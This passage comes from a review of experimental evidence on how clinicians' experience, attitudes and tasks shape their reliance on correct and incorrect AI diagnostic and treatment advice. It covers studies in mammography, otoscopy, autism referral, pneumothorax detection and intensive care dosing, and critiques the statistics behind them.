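Expertise was examined most often, in 34 studies. AI improved the performance of experts and non-experts by similar amounts in nine of them, helped non-experts more in six, and helped experts more in two. (These add up to 17, but the paper's discussion gives a total of 16.) The results on trust were more consistent. Experts trusted the AI less or found it less helpful in four of five studies. They also agreed with it less often in five of ten studies, while the other five found no clear relationship.

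Nineteen studies included explanations, such as a heat map showing which part of a scan influenced the software. Thirteen of these measured performance. Explanations improved it in five, made no difference in six and worsened it in two. In three studies, explanations did more harm when the AI was wrong, because they led clinicians to accept the error.

The effect of correctness was much clearer. Jackson and colleagues found that wrong advice lowered clinicians' performance in nine of the ten studies that tested this. That result is unsurprising, but a safety assessment also requires the size of the fall, which a count of studies cannot provide.

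Clinicians' prior attitudes to AI predicted how readily they accepted its advice in ten of 11 studies, again by the review's own count. In two of these studies, clinicians with negative attitudes accepted the same advice more often when they believed it came from a person. None of the 11 studies tested whether attitudes changed performance, and a sceptical doctor might catch more of the AI's errors or reject more of its good advice.

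Some of the nine studies that found that experts and non-experts gained equally may have been too small to detect a difference. Half of the 45 studies had 86 participants or fewer. Showing that one group benefits more than another takes about four times as many participants as showing an equally large benefit overall, because the researcher has to compare two uncertain estimates, each from half the sample.

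Researchers have paid almost no attention to other potentially important factors. Only one study set a time limit, and another varied whether clinicians saw the AI's advice before or after making their own judgement. Only one study followed clinicians over time, and it lasted two weeks. No study gave clinicians feedback on their performance, although people normally adjust their trust in a tool as they learn when it fails.

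### Pooled results for clinician-AI teams

Four analyses have combined results from many studies to estimate how well people and AI perform together. The most relevant to AI medical devices is *Human-AI teaming in healthcare* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which covers 52 studies in clinical settings. It found that AI can improve clinicians' performance, but that teams rarely achieve full complementarity, where the team outperforms both the clinician alone and the AI alone. Junior clinicians gained more than senior ones, and teams gained more when clinicians saw the case and the AI's output together than when they judged the case before seeing the output.

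The finding on junior clinicians looks firmer than the mixed results in Jackson and colleagues' review, but both could be right. Pooling studies can reveal a modest difference that most individual studies are too small to detect. Juniors also make more errors without AI, so they can gain more from good advice, even if they are no better at recognising bad advice.

The pooled evidence on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, is still too limited to be much use. In *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched up to June 2025 and found ten peer-reviewed studies that compared clinicians with and without such a model. Only two could be combined on diagnostic accuracy. They estimated that clinicians were 1.59 times as likely to be right with the model, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.08 to 32.74, which includes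 both a large loss and a large gain in accuracy.

Two studies that scored diagnosis and management together gave a more precise average, a gain of 4.9 percentage points. Wang and colleagues also calculated a prediction interval, the range in which a new study's result would probably fall. It ran from a loss of 32 points to a gain of 41. A hospital trying to predict results on its own wards would learn more from this interval than from the average. The review found no overall time saving in three studies. Documentation quality improved, but factual error rates remained at about 26% to 36%.

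The two largest analyses cover other fields as well as medicine. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments that appeared between January 2020 and June 2023. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the person and the AI alone by 0.23. In the 2026 update on generative AI by Vaccaro and colleagues, described earlier, these figures were 0.53 and 0.35. This suggests that teams using newer AI still do worse than the better of the two alone, but the uncertainty ranges overlap, so it is not good evidence that teams have become worse.

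### Why averages across tasks can mislead

The 2024 average of −0.23 combines two opposite results. When people were better than the AI at a task, people and AI together outperformed people alone by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. One of the experiments found both results using the same interface for two tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time on each.

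| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. If so, specialists using a device could be more accurate than the device alone, while generalists using the same device could be less accurate than it, though still more accurate than they would be without it.

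The overall average therefore depends on which tasks researchers chose. By a rough calculation, the average would be −0.23 if the AI was better in 69% of comparisons and people were better in 31%. If those shares were reversed and people used AI in the same way, the average would be +0.15, and the main finding would be that teams usually beat both the person and the AI.

Three trials tested doctors with language models and found such different gains in accuracy that an average would describe none of them. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (2026) reports a rise from 37.2% to 57.5%, and compares it with earlier gains of 2 percentage points in a trial by Goh and colleagues and 7 to 10 points in one by Everett and colleagues. The gains may differ partly because Goh's comparison group could consult conventional medical resources, while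 the comparison group in the nephrology trial had no such resources. In all three trials, the model alone scored higher than doctors using it.

Pooling also requires a common measure, and accuracy, the obvious choice, may miss the benefit. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* (2026) describes a randomised study by Guido and colleagues of staff who checked whether cancer patients were eligible for clinical trials. Staff using AI matched the accuracy of a manual review of the records and took much less time. If studies were pooled on accuracy alone, this one would count as showing no effect, although a hospital might value the time saved.

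Manufacturers and regulators can still learn from the averages that adding a clinician to a good device does not reliably produce a better result than the device alone. A claim that the two together outperform either one alone therefore needs its own evidence.

### Research priorities and gaps

In April 2025, Penn State College of Medicine held a two-day conference on AI and human factors, the study of how people work with equipment and systems. According to Penn State Health's *Register now* (2025), the conference aimed to set a research agenda for the next five to seven years. The US research agency AHRQ contributed $33,371. The plan also included a smaller summit of experts and a white paper with their recommendations, according to Penn State's *Artificial Intelligence and Human Factors in Healthcare Quality & Safety*. The project ended in September 2025, but Penn State does not appear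 to have published the white paper, so the experts' priorities are not publicly known.

The reviews' priorities for future research overlap a lot. Jackson and colleagues want researchers to measure attitudes, actions and performance together, follow clinicians over time, test the effect of feedback, and move from simulations to real clinics. Strong and colleagues also ask for longer studies in real settings, with measures suited to each task and links to patient outcomes. Wang and colleagues recommend trials across several hospitals that prioritize safety and errors. These proposals are sensible, but Jackson and colleagues' four recommendations do not mention nurses, who are often the first to see an alert about a deteriorating patient.

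Studies of treatment advice also need more than a repeat of the diagnostic experiments, because treatment decisions may have no agreed correct answer. A fracture is either present or absent, but two intensive care doctors may choose different doses of a drug for good reasons. This makes it hard to judge whether a doctor who followed the AI relied on it too much. Weight of advice avoids this problem, but it measures only how far the doctor moved the dose toward the AI's recommendation.

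*Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* (2026) notes that no experiment has yet given sonographers deliberately wrong AI suggestions while they performed ultrasound scans. Its warnings about automation bias in ultrasound therefore rely on experiments in mammography, chest X-rays and pathology. In *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*, Huang, Zhu and Ni (2026) say that studies of software that drafts medical reports give sparse and inconsistent information about safety, human oversight and workflow.

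The labels in the following table are a judgement of how much researchers know about clinicians' responses to AI, based on the kind of studies as well as their number. Counts out of 140 come from Strong and colleagues, and counts out of 45 come from Jackson and colleagues. Each row covers one feature, and studies of combinations are rarer still. For example, a nurse who receives treatment advice at night falls into three poorly studied rows.

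| | Group or condition | State of the evidence | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician | Qualified doctors | Well studied | 42 of 45 |
| Clinician | Doctors in training | Well studied | 24 of 45 |
| Clinician | Nurses | Nearly unstudied | 3 of 45 |
| Clinician | Ambulance and mental health staff | Nearly unstudied | 1 of 45 each |
| Clinician | Sonographers | Nearly unstudied | No experiment with deliberately wrong output during live scanning |
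| Task | Diagnosis | Well studied | 88 of 140 and 36 of 45, mostly from images |
| Task | Screening and triage | Thinly studied | 20 of 140 and 4 of 45 |
| Task | Treatment decisions | Thinly studied | 26 of 140, of which 4 used patient outcomes; 3 of 45 on prescribing |
| Task | Correcting drafts and codes | Thinly studied | 11 of 140, of which 4 checked the quality of the output |
| Task | Working with a language model | Thinly studied | 3 of 45; 10 studies in the review by Wang and colleagues |
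| Setting | Surveys and simulations | Well studied | 43 of 45 |
| Setting | Ordinary clinical work | Thinly studied | 2 of 45; 11 of 140 focused on implementation |
| Setting | Time pressure | Nearly unstudied | 1 of 45 set a time limit |
| Setting | Night shifts | Nearly unstudied | Neither review describes a study |
| Setting | Months of regular use | Nearly unstudied | 1 of 45 followed clinicians over time, for two weeks |

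## Experience, specialty and attitudes

When AI output is wrong, experienced clinicians usually reach the right answer more often than novices do. But they would also be more accurate than novices if neither group used AI, so their higher accuracy does not show that they resist bad advice. In an experiment with 259 doctors and medical students, wrong output lowered accuracy about as much for the most experienced doctors as for the students.

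### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

In the best-known experiment, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to give each of 50 mammograms a BI-RADS category, a standard code that helps doctors decide how to follow up a breast finding. The radiologists believed an AI was suggesting the categories, but the researchers controlled the suggestions. The first ten were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

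| Experience | Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Approximate 95% range for wrong suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% | 10% to 29% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% | 17% to 33% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% | 34% to 57% |

The ranges are calculated from the published standard deviations, so they account for differences between radiologists but not for the small number of mammograms. Of the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions, a very experienced radiologist typically read five or six correctly, and an inexperienced one two or three. Inexperienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow a suggestion that overstated how suspicious an image was.

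The very experienced group averaged more than 15 years in practice (Radiological Society of North America, *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*, 2023). Dratsch expected incorrect AI suggestions to sway the less experienced readers and was surprised that they swayed the very experienced readers too.

The ten correct suggestions at the start gave radiologists a reason to trust the AI before the errors began. After that, 30% of the suggestions were wrong, and users would probably stop trusting a real device that failed so often. However, they could trust a device that has been right for a year far more than one that has been right for only ten cases. The experiment shows that radiologists at every level can follow wrong suggestions, but it doesn't show how often they would do so with a real device.

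The effect of experience is hard to interpret because the radiologists never read the mammograms unaided. The three groups scored almost the same when the suggestions were right, but they may still have differed in skill, because correct suggestions could have raised the novices' scores to that level. The very experienced radiologists may have resisted the wrong suggestions better, or they may have found the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions easier to read.

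A later mammography experiment suggests that expertise might give limited protection partly because experience is little help with an abnormality that the radiologist barely looks at. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly indicated that there was no cancer. Eye tracking showed that readers looked at the cancers that the AI had missed less often and for less time.

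### Ear infections and autism

The ear study by Hedman and colleagues, mentioned earlier, did measure unaided accuracy. Primary care doctors and medical students in Sweden diagnosed 21 eardrum images, first without help and then with a fictitious AI that was wrong on three of them.

| Clinical experience | Participants | Accuracy on the 18 images the AI got right, alone → with AI | Accuracy on the 3 images the AI got wrong, alone → with AI |
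|---|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 73 | 69% → 83% | 35% → 17% |
| 5 years or less | 78 | 64% → 81% | 40% → 24% |
| 6 to 10 years | 74 | 67% → 83% | 42% → 27% |
| 11 years or more | 34 | 71% → 87% | 56% → 36% |

The most experienced doctors scored highest when the AI was wrong, but only because they started higher. Their scores fell by 20 percentage points, and the students' scores fell by 18. The students lost a larger share of their correct answers, about half compared with about a third for the most experienced doctors. For patients, the fall in percentage points matters more because it gives the number of extra wrong diagnoses.

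Hedman and colleagues conclude that the AI more often misled doctors with less experience. Their published ratios imply that doctors with five years' experience or less abandoned roughly 54% of their correct answers when the AI was wrong, compared with 47% for those with 11 years or more. These figures come from about 94 and 57 judgements, respectively, of the same three images, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

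There is much less evidence from autism. *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (Leroy, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested software that underlines relevant behaviours in a child's records and suggests whether the child has autism. Twenty-one clinicians, 11 of whom had finished their medical training, decided whether to refer children for an autism evaluation. They were right in 20 of 32 cases (62.5%) when the software's suggestion was correct and in 4 of 10 (40.0%) when it was wrong.

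| | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Training not completed | 11 of 16 right (69%) | 0 of 4 right (0%) |
| Training completed | 9 of 16 right (56%) | 4 of 6 right (67%) |

Leroy and colleagues found a statistically significant difference between the two groups in the effect of a wrong suggestion (interaction p = 0.031). They interpret this to mean that expertise suppresses automation bias but can also lead clinicians to dismiss good advice.

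Ten decisions are too few to support that conclusion. The 95% confidence interval for accuracy when the software's suggestion was wrong runs from 0% to 60% for the trainees and from 22% to 96% for the trained clinicians. The statistical test also treated all 42 decisions made with the software as independent, although each clinician made two of them. The ten decisions with wrong suggestions concerned only two children. Six were about the same child, whose records contained a sentence, left in by mistake, saying that the child had autism.

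### Do novices gain most and risk most?

Many researchers think novices have the most to gain from correct AI output and the most to lose from wrong output. Cırıl, Yıldız and Akarca (2026), in *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, support this claim by citing a Taiwanese experiment for the gains and the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues for the risks. The two experiments used different readers and tasks, so neither shows both effects in the same people.

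The Taiwanese study, *Impact of AI Assistance in Pneumothorax Detection on Chest Radiographs* (Ho, Wu and colleagues, 2025), tested how well 18 readers detected pneumothorax, air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, on 125 X-rays. The readers included radiographers, who take X-rays but do not usually make the diagnosis. All 18 read the images without AI and then, a month later, with it. The scores below are areas under the curve that plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The AI alone scored 0.965.

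| Readers (three per group) | Alone | With AI | Gain | Share of the gap to the AI's score that closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board-certified radiologists | 0.908 | 0.933 | 0.025 | 44% |
| Senior radiology residents | 0.850 | 0.889 | 0.039 | 34% |
| Senior radiographers | 0.840 | 0.879 | 0.039 | 31% |
| Junior radiology residents | 0.777 | 0.864 | 0.087 | 46% |
| Other junior doctors | 0.711 | 0.832 | 0.121 | 48% |
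| Junior radiographers | 0.607 | 0.837 | 0.230 | 64% |

Juniors gained more than seniors, and the difference was statistically significant (p = 0.03). Much of the difference reflects the juniors' lower starting scores. The junior radiographers gained nine times as much as the radiologists, but they also started about six times as far below the AI's score. No group reached that score. With three readers per group, all from one hospital, one unusually good or bad reader could change a group's result considerably.

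The experiment by Cırıl and colleagues is larger, with 231 emergency doctors in Türkiye, but every AI output was correct, so it tests only the potential gain. The share of cases in which doctors said they would order a CT scan rose by 25 percentage points among recent graduates after they saw the output, and by 13 to 14 points among more experienced doctors. More scans do not necessarily mean better diagnoses. For small pneumothoraces, the share that doctors either spotted unaided or sent for CT after seeing the output rose by about 30 points among general practitioners, residents and specialists alike. This measure could not fall, because a case the doctor had spotted unaided still counted whatever the doctor did after seeing the output.

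The survey questions also caused problems. In 30% of cases, a doctor's answers before and after the AI output contradicted each other. Without those cases, the overall rise in CT orders shrinks from 18.6 points to 5.1.

Reviews of other imaging tasks also find larger gains among novices. *AI-Assisted Fracture Detection in Orthopedic and Trauma Imaging* reports that trainees, emergency doctors and other non-specialists generally improved most. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* found the same in several of 13 studies, but many of those had only one reader at a given level of experience.

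There is less evidence that novices also lose the most when the advice is wrong. Jackson and colleagues found two studies in which experts followed wrong advice less often than non-experts. But the ear study, which measured gains and losses in the same people, found similar changes at every level of experience. Correct output added 14 to 17 points, and wrong output took away 15 to 20.

Experts may also benefit less from correct advice. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* tested doctors on Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer. After correct AI advice, non-experts were more likely than experts to correct a wrong answer. Experts were more likely to change a right answer to a wrong one, even though the advice matched their original answer. These changes look more like inconsistency than resistance to the AI.

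Fairly good evidence shows that novices gain the most from AI when reading images, largely because they start with less skill. It is plausible but unproven that they also face the most risk. A hospital that restricts a device to senior staff would probably lose much of the benefit, and it would not know whether the restriction had prevented much harm.

### How juniors and seniors used AICare

*Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (Zhu, Sui and colleagues, 2026) studied how clinicians work with AICare, a tool that estimates the risk that a dialysis patient will die within a year or that a woman expecting twins or more will give birth early. The tool also plots how the risk has changed over time. Sixteen clinicians each assessed five patients with the tool and five without.

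Senior clinicians inspected points on the risk curve more often than juniors (an average of 2.1 times versus 0.6) and more often compared a patient's current results with earlier ones (1.7 versus 0.4). With AICare, average time per case rose from 114 to 132 seconds for seniors and fell from 111 to 75 seconds for juniors, but neither change was statistically significant. Zhu and colleagues conclude that juniors used the tool as a "cognitive scaffold" to organise their thinking, while seniors used it to challenge the AI's reasoning.

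This may be right, but the recordings covered only 12 people, three of them juniors. The paper defines a junior as someone with five years' experience or less, but all three came from a hospital where only one participant fits that definition. The other two were most likely the hospital's nurses, who each had 11 to 15 years' experience. If so, the study may have found a difference between nurses and doctors rather than between novices and experts.

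Zhu and colleagues compared accuracy for only eight clinicians, all at that hospital. With AICare, the five seniors' accuracy rose from 56% to 80%, while the three juniors' fell from 73% to 60%. Neither change was statistically significant, and the juniors' fall was a difference of two judgements out of 15. More clicking also doesn't necessarily mean more careful checking. Several clinicians complained that the risk chart was cluttered, and some may have clicked just to make sense of it.

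### Years in practice, skill and familiarity with AI

Studies often use "experience" to mean different things. In the 34 studies of expertise that Jackson and colleagues reviewed, researchers usually identified experts by years in practice or level of training, neither of which measures how well someone performs the task being studied.

The studies above give several examples of the difference. In the ear study, medical students who had recently completed their ear, nose and throat course scored 64% unaided, slightly more than doctors with up to five years' experience (61%). Eleven of the 34 doctors in the most experienced group were still training as specialists. Among the Turkish emergency doctors, those with four to ten years' experience detected 91% of pneumothoraces unaided, while those with more than ten years' experience detected 83%. The senior radiographers in Taiwan read X-rays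 about as well as the senior radiology residents, despite their different training.

*Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024) examined several of these factors separately. In the data it analysed, 140 radiologists rated the probability of 15 findings on chest X-rays from 0 to 100, with and without AI. The AI's effect varied a lot between radiologists. It increased one radiologist's average error by 1.3 points and reduced another's by 1.4. Without AI, average errors ranged from about 6 to 14 points.

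Years in practice, specialising in chest radiology and previous use of AI tools did not predict which radiologists would benefit from AI, either separately or together. When Yu and colleagues divided the radiologists using all three, the group expected to gain more improved by 0.07 points (95% confidence interval −0.24 to 0.38) and the other group by 0.09 (−0.23 to 0.41). These intervals are too wide to rule out a modest difference, but the results do not support using any of these characteristics to decide which radiologists should have AI.

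Unaided skill did not reliably predict the benefit either. It can appear to because of regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually good or bad result to be followed by a more ordinary one. Suppose two equally skilled radiologists read the same X-rays without AI and one has an unlucky day. That radiologist will probably do better on the next reading even if the AI contributes nothing, so the AI will seem to have helped the apparently weaker reader more. Yu and colleagues found a strong but false relationship when they measured skill and benefit on the same cases. When they used different cases for each, the relationship was no longer statistically significant.

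This is compatible with the Taiwanese result. Ho and colleagues avoided the problem by grouping readers by job and seniority rather than by test scores. Their readers also ranged from first-year radiographers to qualified radiologists, whereas Yu and colleagues studied only radiologists. AI could help a novice radiographer more than a radiologist even if nobody can predict which radiologists it will help.

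More recent work has measured how clinicians use AI advice as well as how accurate they are. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) asked 223 dermatologists to classify 24 skin lesions as benign or malignant before and after seeing AI advice. They also measured the dermatologists' medical experience and, separately, several personal traits, including a general tendency to trust technology and enjoyment of demanding thinking. More experienced dermatologists relied on the AI less, but the effect was small.

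It is doubtful that this scepticism helped patients. The dermatologists kept 1,245 of the 1,384 wrong answers that the AI could have corrected, and gave up 82 of the 569 right answers that it contradicted. The AI improved their accuracy by only one percentage point. Ignoring good advice was a much bigger problem in this group than following bad advice, and experience probably made that problem worse.

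A radiologist who is familiar with AI from using five other products may still know nothing about when a sixth one fails. Jackson and colleagues found that knowing more about AI either did not affect clinicians' performance or harmed it, although only two studies had tested this. *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews a trial in which AI-literacy training did not stop wrong advice from misleading doctors.

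### Attitudes before using the device

A clinician's attitude before using an AI device can help predict whether they will accept its advice. Of the 11 studies of prior attitudes that Jackson and colleagues reviewed, four linked negative attitudes to AI with lower acceptance of its advice, and one found no effect on decisions. The studies measured different things, though, including trust in AI, clinicians' confidence in their own ability, and differences in how clinicians responded to the same advice from an AI and from a person.

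A doctor who distrusts all software may reject good and bad advice alike, while one whose self-confidence is justified may reject mainly the bad. One study in the review found that more self-confident clinicians were less likely to follow wrong advice. Among the dermatologists, a general tendency to trust technology increased trust in the AI and therefore reliance on it. Küper and colleagues recommend help with spotting AI errors for less experienced doctors who readily trust technology, and encouragement for experienced doctors to reconsider their first answers.

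In interviews for *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, a radiologist with 13 years' experience said that their confidence in reading films affected how much they believed the AI. Another, with 24 years' experience, said that some colleagues ignore AI because they think it can never outperform them. These accounts suggest that attitude and experience influence each other, so a study that measures only one may wrongly attribute the other's effect to it.

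Attitudes also vary with how ill the patient is. In a survey of 57 clinicians reported in *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, 75% said they would trust AI for stable ward patients, but only 44% for critically ill patients in intensive care. This difference would not show up in answers to a single general question about trust in AI.

Clinicians' attitudes to AI can also change quickly. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial of AI for diagnosis, the share of clinicians open to using AI for complex reasoning rose from 91% to 99% after they tried the tool. Researchers testing whether attitude affects reliance therefore need to measure attitude before clinicians use the device. A favourable attitude measured afterwards may simply be a result of the device performing well.

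A questionnaire might help a hospital predict which doctors will accept AI advice, but there is no evidence yet that it could identify which doctors will make better decisions with that advice.

### Other professions, lasting differences and multiple tasks

Research on nurses is only beginning. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) reports a pilot in which 59 nurses and nine physicians each accepted or rejected AI recommendations for 21 written cases. Nine physicians are too few for a reliable comparison of the two professions. Written cases also leave out much of a nurse's situation on a ward. A nurse who believes an alert may still need a doctor's agreement before treatment can start, and one who doubts it may have to explain why they did nothing. Results from doctors who diagnose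 images on their own are a poor guide to either situation. Pharmacists, paramedics and sonographers need their own studies for the same reason.

It is also unclear whether some clinicians consistently over-rely on AI more than others. Most experiments include too few wrong outputs to measure this for an individual. Each participant in the ear study saw three, so their score on those images could only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. No participant in the autism study saw more than one. Researchers would need to show each clinician many more wrong outputs, on at least two occasions, and check whether the same people followed them each time. Until then, hospitals have little basis for labelling particular doctors as over-reliant.

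The same clinician may also respond differently from one task to another. A breast radiologist might overrule the software on a mammogram but accept its answer on a child's wrist X-ray. None of the experiments described here gave the same clinicians two different kinds of clinical task. Yu and colleagues covered 15 findings, but all were on chest X-rays. If the breast radiologist over-relied on the software only for the wrist X-ray, the likely cause would be a lack of skill at that task, whereas over-reliance on both tasks would more likely reflect a general tendency to defer to software.

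## Type of task and type of AI error

A clinician's response to AI output may depend on the task as much as on the clinician. A wildly wrong drug dose can look odd at a glance, but when software misses a tumour, it displays nothing for the clinician to question. Several properties of a task could therefore change how AI output affects clinicians, but researchers have tested few of them directly. Most of the evidence comes from comparing experiments that also differ in other ways.

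### Whether the clinician can check the answer

Clinicians probably check AI output less when checking takes more effort. A pharmacist can compare a suggested dose with a reference table in seconds, but a radiologist confirming that a chest scan contains no nodules has to search the whole scan, which is the work the software was supposed to save. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites earlier research that found more automation bias when the output took more effort to verify. The clinical experiments below don't test this directly, because none of them varied only how hard the output was to check.

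### Unsafe doses in a simulated intensive care unit

Even when there is no agreed right dose, an extreme one can be plainly dangerous. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, tested whether doctors would catch such doses. Thirty-eight intensive care doctors worked in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each doctor saw six patients with sepsis and chose an hourly rate of intravenous fluid and a dose of noradrenaline, a drug that raises blood pressure. A screen then showed doses that the researchers had invented but presented as an AI's recommendations, and the doctors could change their own. Finally, they said whether they would stop a machine that was about to give the recommended doses automatically.

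Each doctor saw four safe dose recommendations and two unsafe ones, which were far too high or too low for one or both drugs. One unsafe recommendation was a large increase in noradrenaline for a patient with infected, leaking heart valves and raised blood pressure.

| Doctor's response | Unsafe recommendations (76) | Safe recommendations (152) |
|---|---|---|
| Would stop it | 83% | 29% |
| Wanted a senior or second opinion after seeing it | 57% | 36% |
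| Would stop it or wanted another opinion | 92% | Not reported |

The paper's abstract compares 92% for unsafe advice with 29% for safe advice, but only the 92% includes doctors who just wanted another opinion. Without that group, doctors would have stopped 83% of unsafe recommendations and 29% of safe ones. They would have let about one unsafe recommendation in six go ahead, and asking for help protects the patient only if a colleague is available and notices the problem. The 29% is not an under-reliance rate, because nobody knows the best dose for these patients. Doctors with identical information chose widely different doses even before they saw the AI's advice.

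A doctor could also stop an unsafe recommendation and still prescribe a dose closer to it than they had planned. The weight of advice did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe recommendations. Noradrenaline doses moved by an average of 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute after unsafe advice and 0.01 after safe advice, probably because the unsafe doses were further from what the doctors had planned. Fluid rates moved less after unsafe advice, by 40 millilitres an hour compared with 80 after safe advice.

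In one of each doctor's two unsafe cases, the nurse then made up to three scripted attempts to change the doctor's mind. Thirty-six of the 38 doctors kept to their decision. The other two, both junior, had wanted to stop the unsafe recommendation but now accepted it. With so few doctors, the true share who would give way could be from about 1% to 18%. None of the doctors who had accepted an unsafe dose changed their minds, but there were at most 13 of them, so the experiment provides little evidence on whether a colleague can correct a bad decision.

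Eye-tracking glasses produced usable data for 19 doctors. Their eyes settled on the AI screen 37% more often after unsafe recommendations than after safe ones (960 times on average, compared with 700). But they did not look significantly more at the AI's explanations, and they did not go back to the chart, the monitor or the patient to investigate. They may have recognised the danger by comparing the AI's dose with the one they had just chosen. That comparison would work less well if the AI's dose were wrong by 20%, or if the doctor saw it before choosing their own.

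Doctors on a real ward would probably stop fewer than 83% of unsafe recommendations. The unsafe doses in the simulation were extreme, the doctors had no time pressure, and they knew that nobody had yet tested the AI prospectively.

### Difficult cases

Clinicians have more reason to take advice when they are unsure. Jackson and colleagues found two studies in which less confident clinicians were more likely to switch to the AI's answer. If the AI is also less accurate on the cases clinicians are unsure about, they will rely on it most when it is least reliable. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes a pathology experiment in which readers followed wrong suggestions on hard cases. But in the small veterinary experiment, Fogliato and colleagues did not detect a link between the difficulty of a finding and how often readers revised their judgement.

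How much clinicians gain from AI may also depend on how difficult the case is. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, asked 13 family doctors to hold 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. In 140 of them, an AI assistant listened and suggested diagnoses. The doctors could submit up to three diagnoses, and the share of consultations in which one was correct was 12 percentage points higher with the assistant. In the hardest quarter of cases the gain was 44 points, but in the easiest quarter doctors did 8 points worse with the assistant.

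That contrast is probably exaggerated. The researchers, who include staff of the assistant's manufacturer, defined hard cases as those that doctors without AI had got wrong. They had only about three consultations without AI per case. If three doctors happened to miss an ordinary case, it would count as hard, and the next doctor would probably do better on it with or without AI. The researchers call the analysis exploratory.

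The same experiment shows why over-reliance is hard to measure on difficult cases. When the assistant's leading suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave the same wrong diagnosis in 57% of consultations, compared with 40% for doctors who could not see it. The adjusted difference was 17 points (95% confidence interval −3 to 37). Much of the apparent over-reliance therefore came from cases that misled both the doctors and the software.

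### Rare diseases

Screening mammography finds three or four cancers per 1,000 women, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, whereas in a standard laboratory search the target is present half the time. People miss a larger share of targets when the targets are rare. *The message matters* cites research that found this effect among expert mammogram readers in a clinical setting. Correct marks from software reduce these misses, but Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, notes that incorrect marks make searches worse.

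Prevalence also changes how much a clinician should trust the output. Suppose software detects 90% of cancers and correctly clears 90% of women without cancer. If half the women in a test set have cancer, 90% of its warnings are correct. If four in every 1,000 women at a screening clinic have cancer, the software flags about four women with cancer and 100 without for every 1,000 screened. Fewer than 4% of its warnings are then correct, while more than 99.9% of its all-clears are. A radiologist who learns from experience could reasonably doubt the warnings and trust the all-clears, and might then make more omission errors.

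Radiologists who used AI to look for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, showed a similar pattern. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) studied a rollout between 2019 and 2022 and found that radiologists agreed with 97% of the AI's negative outputs and 84% of its positive ones. These rates do not show how often an incorrect negative output misled a radiologist.

There is no direct evidence that prevalence changes reliance on AI. Jackson and colleagues do not list prevalence among the factors in their 45 studies. In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, an experiment without AI, both experts and novices adjusted to a new prevalence only when they received feedback. Clinicians who learn to use a device on a set of cases with many cancers might therefore keep unsuitable habits when they move to ordinary screening.

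### How often and how visibly the AI errs

Clinicians may become complacent about a device that rarely errs. *MDEF-AI*, a proposed framework for evaluating clinical AI, cites a risk analysis that listed high accuracy as a cause of automation bias, along with time pressure and attention-grabbing displays. But higher accuracy can still reduce the total number of errors that clinicians accept. For example, if wrong outputs fall from 100 to 20 per 1,000 cases while the share of them that clinicians accept rises from 50% to 90%, accepted errors fall from 50 to 18.

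Experiments have not established how quickly acceptance rises as accuracy improves. The experiments described here did not vary the error rate alone, and in most of them the AI made far more errors than a good device would. It was wrong in a third of the intensive care cases. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports an experiment in which the AI was wrong on 28 of 60 mammograms. These experiments could therefore understate how readily clinicians accept a rare error.

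*Comprehensive deep learning-assisted multi-condition analysis of knee MRI studies* comes closest to a comparison. In this experiment, software raised inexperienced residents' sensitivity from 53% to 73% but lowered their specificity from 78% to 74%. Both measures improved for the conditions on which the software was more reliable, but those conditions may also have been easier to see.

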